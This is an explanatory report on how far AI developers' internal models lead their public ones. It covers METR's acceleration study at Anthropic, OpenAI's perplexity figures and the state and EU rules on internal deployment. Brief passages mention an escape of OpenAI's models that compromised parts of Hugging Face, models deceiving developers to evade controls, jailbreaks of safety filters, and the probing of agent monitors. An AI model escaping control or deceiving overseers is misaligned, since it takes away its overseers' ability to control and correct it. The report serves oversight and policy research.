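| 6 | Benchmark trends | None | None | A range that depends on an assumed lag | Hard to count, since the method identifies no particular model |

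Anonymous tests are arguably the best evidence of a model's ability, because outsiders can ask the model their own questions. A leak covers more, but outsiders usually can't verify it.

Staff remarks vary too much to rank easily. Anthropic's confirmation of the Mythos leak was specific, and later evidence supported it. Altman's promise, reported by The Decoder, that the model codenamed Spud could "really accelerate the economy" gave outsiders nothing to measure. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that Anthropic had "line of sight" to 80% "over the medium term" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 2%. That timeframe is too vague to show what Anthropic had at the time. Staff can also be sincerely mistaken, as OpenAI's researchers were about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

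### The six-month rule of thumb

People who discuss unreleased models often assume these models are about six months ahead of public ones. The figure doesn't seem to be based on any systematic measurement. In one online discussion in 2025, a participant who usually relied on it said they didn't know whether it was a good estimate, and another replied that internal models weren't six months ahead in general.

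The rule is probably based largely on GPT-4, which OpenAI had for about seven months before releasing it. The wait for o1 was longer. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts it at ten months, from November 2023, when the project known as Q* already existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two to nine months, also includes six months.

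These cases only weakly support a general rule. People know about the delays before GPT-4 and o1 partly because the delays were long and the models were important. The delays are also measured from different stages of development, since Q* may have been an early research result while GPT-4 had already finished pretraining.

More recent waits were mostly shorter. The public got a model of Mythos Preview's class 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff first used the original, and a model that matched OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad result a little over four months after OpenAI announced it. Neither interval starts at the end of training, so six months could still be right for some models if developers had them long before using or announcing them.

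Some researchers expect a lag of around this size in future. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, suggests that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It also says that delays before Mythos made little practical difference because successive models were so similar. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, claimed that companies increasingly kept internal systems with "capabilities considerably ahead" of public models. Their example was OpenAI's Olympiad model, which showed a clear lead in mathematics but not in general ability.

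Company staff have described a smaller gap. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in mid-2024 that the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, in a remark quoted by Willison. She was arguing that OpenAI's gradual releases helped people prepare, so she had a reason to play down the gap. Months later, OpenAI released o1, which was much better than earlier models at some kinds of reasoning. Her remark may have been fair for ordinary use but misleading for mathematics.

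The tools a developer's staff use are also evidence. Anthropic blocked OpenAI from its public coding tool for breaking the tool's terms, and OpenAI's employees would have had less reason to use that tool if they had a much better one internally. This doesn't rule out a six-month lead, because an internal model may be too slow or unpolished for daily work, and Anthropic may have been ahead in coding.

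Buck and Anders offer the most careful estimate, though it concerns information rather than ability. Buck guesses that joining a frontier developer would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the median answer from staff he has asked was similar. He is already well connected, so the figure would be larger for most people. It covers safety methods and company politics as well as models. He thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, because waiting would put them at a disadvantage to competitors.

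If internal models were only 2.5 months ahead, the lead would be hard to distinguish from the error in a single ECI score. Epoch AI could detect a six-month lead if developers let it test their internal models.

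## What has been measured on unreleased models

Two disclosures in November 2026 included measurements of models that only the developers' staff could use. METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, and OpenAI published figures on how well its models, including an unreleased one, predict text. Both are mainly about how fast models are improving, so outsiders still have to work out the size of the capability gap themselves.

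### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do AI research. METR released the public version of their findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

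Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that AI agents had spent on them
- past improvements in algorithms, in the use of data and in the use of chips
- the computing power that Anthropic had used for training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
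- code output, spending on AI agents and surveys of how much AI helped each team
- internal documents on research that AI had done on its own.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though by agreement the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. The two Anthropic researchers who know most about measuring this kind of acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide data because it was too sensitive.

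No outsider is known to have had this much access before, but METR mostly checked Anthropic's own measurements. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. It does accept free use of models from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

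The data covered three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic supplied these labels for the report and uses other codenames internally. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than any model the public has seen.

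### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The conclusion is a judgement, and METR's team still disagreed about it after seeing the internal evidence. METR explains that a marked acceleration would have been surprising beforehand, because further improvements tend to get harder to find and past progress depended on using more computing power. Most of the project's staff nevertheless came to accept a figure of about two.

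The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. It combines scores from about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another of hugobowne's notes. Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting its best scores against time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The speed-up is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one.

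METR reports that the slope became 1.9 times as steep after the bend in October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated the earlier slope at about 14 to 16 AECI points a year. If it was 15, the later slope is 28.5 points a year, so Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

The date chosen for the bend can greatly change the result. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its figures gave a speed-up of 1.86 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 but 4.28 with the bend at Opus 4.6, a slightly later model. A late bend leaves so few models after it that a single strong one can substantially change the slope of the line. By November, METR had a year of scores after the bend, so its estimate is more robust than the April estimates.

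| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |
| AECI with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 |
| Range under other analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

Lorica gives the last two rows. The 1.4 figure matters most for the industry as a whole. It may be lower than the 1.9 figure because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Suppose the usual pace is 15 points a year, and in one year the rivals' best model goes from 100 points to 115 while Anthropic's goes from 95 to 120. Anthropic gains 25 points, which is 1.67 times the usual pace. The best model from any company gains only 20 points, from 100 to 120, which is 1.33 times the usual pace.

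METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later growth look more impressive. But the investigation covered only Anthropic, so if other companies also had strong unreleased models, the combined trend leaves them out and the figure of 1.4 is too low.

AECI could overstate or understate progress for other reasons. It concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

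### What the unreleased models changed

Before METR's report, Anthropic had published a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included new models Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, a speed-up of 1.7 gives 25.5 points a year and 1.9 gives 28.5. Leaving out the newest models therefore lowered the estimate by about 3 points a year, which is five to six weeks of progress at the new pace.

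This is a small change given the uncertainty, since METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both figures. The unreleased models mattered more for explaining the trend. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only public models could reasonably think that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7, a public model, fitted that explanation, since it scored about 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview had scored nearly 6 above it.

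After a single jump, later models would have followed a line parallel to the old one. Mowshowitz says a single jump no longer explains the scores once the internal models are included, because the scores kept rising at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff could have seen this months before anyone outside did, since Model 2 finished training in July.

Outside forecasts were also too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5.

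### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Anthropic uses more computing power each year, but it also did so during the slower period. According to 80,000 Hours' account of METR's reasoning, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

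METR's best guess, held tentatively, is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. It thinks other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. The simplest interpretation is that AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress. If models now improve at twice the old pace, AI contributes 0.8 of the additional 1.0, and without it Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then be multiplying Anthropic's progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

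Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and does little research entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

The staff's estimates of their own productivity were far higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

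METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, suppose half the time in a research project goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten. The project would then take 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, or about 54%, so it would finish only about 1.8 times as fast.

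People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR said the survey had too small a sample and too few gradations in its questions, and objected to how Anthropic had framed it. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The polls are still somewhat useful for comparing models over time. If staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a doubling in their estimates from one model to the next suggests that the newer model helps them considerably more. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but this evidence couldn't establish it without the benchmark scores.

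### The August risk report and the factor of two

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems. It also reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that its research speed had doubled.

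According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", as it had in its previous report, but was less sure of the rating, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

A factor of two matters because of a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing the risks of its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when both of these are true:

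1. The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. It is plausible that AI is the cause, and not growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to be monitoring all of its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal by the time it crosses this threshold.

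METR compared the public risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so the public doesn't know how large the understatement is.

The two companies' staff could also have been answering slightly different questions. Benzinga says Anthropic compared its research speed with how fast it would go without AI, while METR's headline figure compares present progress with past progress. Using METR's October estimates, the simple calculation above gives a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7, which is also below two. That difference wouldn't fully justify the August report, because METR had seen the private version and still found the public version's estimate too low.

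In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold", presumably the factor-of-two line. Model 2 finished training that month, either before or after the 15th, so it may or may not have been one of those models.

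By early November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view, acknowledging in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

Her reading is reasonable but not certain. METR measured the speed-up against Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period in those years, the policy's baseline would be higher and the speed-up smaller. But the policy also counts progress that the company expects, so Anthropic could reach the threshold before its benchmark scores show a full doubling.

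### The redactions and Anthropic's defence of them

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, and it could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

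Another redaction covers the analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages or technical limits that could slow further progress. METR reports that it saw no major bottlenecks for the next 12 months, which matters for whether faster research will lead to still faster research. It also says that its view changed several times during the investigation and that it isn't confident in the result. Because the analysis is redacted, readers can't judge which of METR's views was best supported.

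METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Outsiders might also interpret the hidden evidence differently, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential details from speeding up rival developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that the investigation was separate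 from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

McCandlish's argument is stronger for methods, which a rival could copy, than for results such as the scores of internal models, from which a rival could learn how far ahead Anthropic is but not how it got there. A score can still help a competitor decide how much to spend. OpenAI took that risk 17 days later, when it published a result of this kind. Nathan Calvin, who follows AI policy, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains the equivalent figures for Anthropic, though he has no private information about it.

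The redactions may hide evidence for a larger speed-up, evidence for a smaller one, or both. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. METR gave a figure of about two after seeing everything, so the hidden evidence probably did not point clearly against that figure.

### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI's disclosure uses a much older measure than AECI. A language model predicts text by giving every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity measures how low a probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next in a text it had not trained on:

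log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, *p*₂ to the correct second token, and so on for all *n* tokens. Suppose a test text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −2.30. Their average is −1.15, so the log-perplexity is 1.15.

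Perplexity is *e* raised to that number, which gives about 3.2 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. No model could reach that on real text, because a sentence or a program can usually continue in more than one sensible way.

Small per-token differences between models add up over a text. If one model has a log-perplexity of 0.91 and another 0.76, the second assigns the correct version of a 100-token passage a probability *e*¹⁵ (about 3 million) times as high.

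### OpenAI's figures of 22 November

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the figures cover OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and were measured on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. Pachocki argues that benchmarks become less informative over time while progress in pretraining stays informative, and he wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

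The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice for language models.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
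| Range in which OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki links these levels to what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning. In models below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began after it switched to a model at about 0.76.

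OpenAI made these connections after the fact. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. The measure can therefore show that an internal model predicts better than a public one, but not what else that internal model can do.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, in a chart of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although almost three years separated them. Pretraining then improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large drop in log-perplexity by GPT-6.2. The chart also includes OpenAI's next internal model, which scored better still. OpenAI therefore already had a stronger pretrained model five days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

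OpenAI agrees that its progress accelerated steeply in 2026, but its explanation differs from METR's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly automation, though AI did contribute to the design of its latest models. The two explanations don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI was describing only pretraining, while AECI also reflects post-training. The companies may also have sped up for different reasons.

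### Limits of the measure and doubts about the curve

OpenAI lists several weaknesses of log-perplexity as a metric, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Developers use different training data and test texts, so their published numbers aren't automatically comparable. A given log-perplexity doesn't correspond to success on any particular task. Letting a model reason at length before answering makes it more capable without changing its log-perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

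Log-perplexity can fail to reflect large gains in capability. It barely fell between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the length of the programming tasks that models could complete grew from minutes to hours. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that progress to post-training and reasoning.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape, with its long flat stretch and sudden drop, could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test text. He also notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the figures for the change.

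A change of tokeniser can hide progress. Suppose the log-probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens add up to −900. If the old tokeniser splits the text into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If a new one splits it into 900 longer tokens, the log-perplexity rises to 1.00, and the model seems worse even though it predicts the text as a whole equally well. OpenAI's newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer and longer tokens, so later models may have improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart suggests.

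This would make the flat stretch partly an illusion, but if the models involved all used the newer tokeniser, it wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 or the difference between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Comparing two recent models from one company on the same test text avoids most of the problems of comparing models from different companies.

HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on the same data and got a result close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, so a comparison between companies is at least possible. But OpenAI's models may have trained on code similar in style to the test text, which would give them an advantage that has little to do with general ability.

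### The gap in points and months

METR's headline findings give rates of improvement, not the distance between Anthropic's internal and public models, but they allow a rough minimum for the time lag in early November. If Model 2 was better than any public model, as 80,000 Hours describes it, Anthropic had passed the best public model by the end of July. The lag would then have been at least 97 days, or a little over three months, when METR published its report on 5 November.

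Model 4 finished training about two to three months after Model 2. At 28.5 AECI points a year, that implies an improvement of roughly 5 to 7 points, or about 4 to 10 points across METR's confidence interval for the speed-up. The full gap would be larger by however much Model 2 already exceeded the best public model.

The release of Fable 5.2 implied a similar gap for 8 November, of at least 5 points on Epoch's index. The agreement is encouraging but is only weak evidence, because points on the two indices aren't interchangeable and the AECI estimate assumes steady progress between the models. That estimate also relies on a podcast's brief description of the models rather than published scores.

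The gap at Anthropic probably shrank sharply on 9 November, when the company released Fable 5.2 to the public. Mowshowitz judged Model 4 to be reasonably close to the model behind Fable 5.2. If that is right, the remaining gap was small, at least until Anthropic finished another model. METR's report came out four days before the release, so it described the gap when it was unusually wide.

OpenAI's chart shows that its next internal model predicts code better than GPT-6.2, but that gain can't be converted even roughly into practical progress, because the same drop in log-perplexity has accompanied very different amounts of progress at different times. The figures also describe models before post-training, so the next internal model could be well ahead of GPT-6.2 in raw ability and still be months from doing useful work, as GPT-4 was in August 2022.

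## What governments are told about unreleased models

Anthropic chose to let METR look inside the company, but governments can require companies to report. Three US states and the EU have passed laws that apply, or may apply, to models that only a developer's staff can use. These laws mostly concern catastrophic risk, so a regulator could receive every required report and still not know how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.

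### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party other than an outside evaluator, so internal use isn't deployment.

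The definition of deployment determines what the public learns about a model. When a developer deploys a model, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its risk assessments. For internal use, it must publish only a general framework for managing the risks. The developer reports on the risks themselves to the state in confidence.

California's *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), an analysis for lawmakers, explains that amendments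 removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same summaries, but developers who want a different schedule need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must also register their owners and contact details, but don't have to list their models. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's and Illinois' laws provide for sharing incident reports but don't mention sharing the summaries.

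The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require independent yearly audits. From 2028, an auditor with access to unredacted documents must check each large developer's compliance and internal controls, though the audit does not cover how capable the models are. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

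| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Covers purely internal models | Yes | Yes, if the company develops or runs them partly in New York | Yes | Disputed |
| Regular report | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Risk summary every three months | Detailed report when a model goes on the market |
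| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency | AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Public information | Framework, reports on released models | Framework, reports on released models | The same, plus redacted audits | Little, since reports go to regulators |

In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

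The states define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that doubled the speed of a company's research would not belong in a summary for that reason alone.

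The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The theft of an unreleased model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If nobody is hurt and the harm isn't catastrophic, a developer must report an incident only when a model has deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It isn't clear that the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which compromised parts of Hugging Face, would qualify.

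### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply when a company places a model on the market, which may never happen with a model used only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the law's coverage of internal deployment as an open question.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) draws on Pistillo's work to argue that the Act would cover most internal models that do real work in the EU:

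1. A company that connects a model to tools and to its own infrastructure has built an AI system.
2. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".
3. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

The recital also contains an exemption that weakens this argument. The duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps build the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, but a company could dispute that. The Act separately exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think speeding up commercial AI development wouldn't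 qualify for this second exemption.

Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with the Act. Under the code, a detailed Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The detailed report should also be due for these models if Recital 97 counts internal use as placing a model on the market, which is disputed.

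The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed a computing threshold, so the Commission could learn about a model before training ends. A company could argue that this duty doesn't cover a model it never intends to sell.

### Three claimed gaps

Kwon and Casper studied the EU, California and New York rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They identified three gaps:

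- **Unclear scope.** Rules often don't settle when research becomes deployment. The two state laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word.
- **Fixed checks on changing systems.** A company could assess a model in January and then retrain it and give it new tools every day in February. By March the model might be much more capable, although the company had judged each change too small to report.
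- **Missing information.** Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code and weights, but they would have to know which company to ask.

The wording of SB 53 only partly supports the claim about scope. The word "extensively" appears once, in the list of topics that a company's public framework must cover. The duty to send summaries is in a separate clause and applies to any internal use, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that its staff don't use a model extensively.

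A more serious weakness is that the clause covers "any assessment", so it applies only once the company has made one. The company has to publish a plan for assessing the risks of internal use and follow it, but the law doesn't set how soon after training an assessment must take place. If the plan called for assessments twice a year, staff could use a new model for months before a summary had to mention it.

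The second gap may be wider than Kwon and Casper suggest. They describe California's reports as quarterly, but the law lets a company set a longer interval if that interval is reasonable. Even three months is enough time for models to improve by about 7 AECI points at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic.

Illinois passed its law after their paper came out, and the audits partly address the third gap. An auditor could discover that a company had left a model out of its assessments, though not before 2028. State laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At its April 2026 revenue of $30 billion a year, Anthropic took in that amount about every 18 minutes. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

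Employees could reveal what a company leaves out. California and Illinois have new protections for staff who report dangers, but these cover only people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher outside those roles who noticed a sudden jump in capability would have to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

Kwon and Casper compare these arrangements with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before testing a drug on people. In both industries, regulators learn about a risk before the product reaches the public.

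### What companies could disclose

State laws require a summary but don't specify which facts about a model it must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a list of facts to disclose. The proposal also covers released models if staff use them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, since these models can cause serious harm inside a company too.

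Their list has four categories, and they prioritize one question in each because outsiders would learn a lot from the answer and providing it would put little burden on the company.

| Category | Priority question | Other proposed disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in important fields? | Scores on tests of AI research and programming; the share of internal computing that runs internal models |
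| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Types of task; how long models work without human direction |
| Safety mitigations | What protections are in place? | Attempts to defeat those protections; scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond? | Forbidden uses; who has access; how often the company reviews its rules |

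The priority question on capabilities directly addresses the capability gap, which no state law does. It calls for only a broad answer, such as whether internal models are far better at hacking than released ones. Test scores would be more precise, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may soon be too easy for the best models. The share of computing would also help, because extra computing makes a model more capable.

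One proposal is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly change how they use internal models. A report tied to each product release would miss work that doesn't lead to a product. The public would get a general version, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

A company's report may be untrue, though Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That record is useful only if someone can check it, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders often can't without access to the models.

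### What companies share voluntarily

Government testers have had access to unreleased systems without a law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their safety filters to the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways around the filters, including encoded messages and "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of request. The companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

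Officials also learned of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.2 before their release, but in each case the company had already decided to test or launch the model. Officials might not learn of a model that a company plans to keep internal.

Independent evaluators have seen more of what companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026, the first to compare internal deployment across companies. Separately, METR's David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In both cases, METR checked things that a written summary could have left out.

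In September 2026, Amodei promised in his first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay that Anthropic would let outside experts work within the company as embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described the accord as a way for the companies to "self-police".

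We still need to check what the embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors had delivered by December. Because the accord is voluntary, a government can't use it to force a company to hand over an auditor's findings. Embedded evaluators would probably learn of a new model sooner than any government office, but this would help governments only if the evaluators were free to tell them.

### The case against wider disclosure

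Companies have reason to worry that rivals could learn from their reports. Knowing about a large pretraining run months before release would help a competitor plan, and news that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements, then publishing some of those details after a delay.

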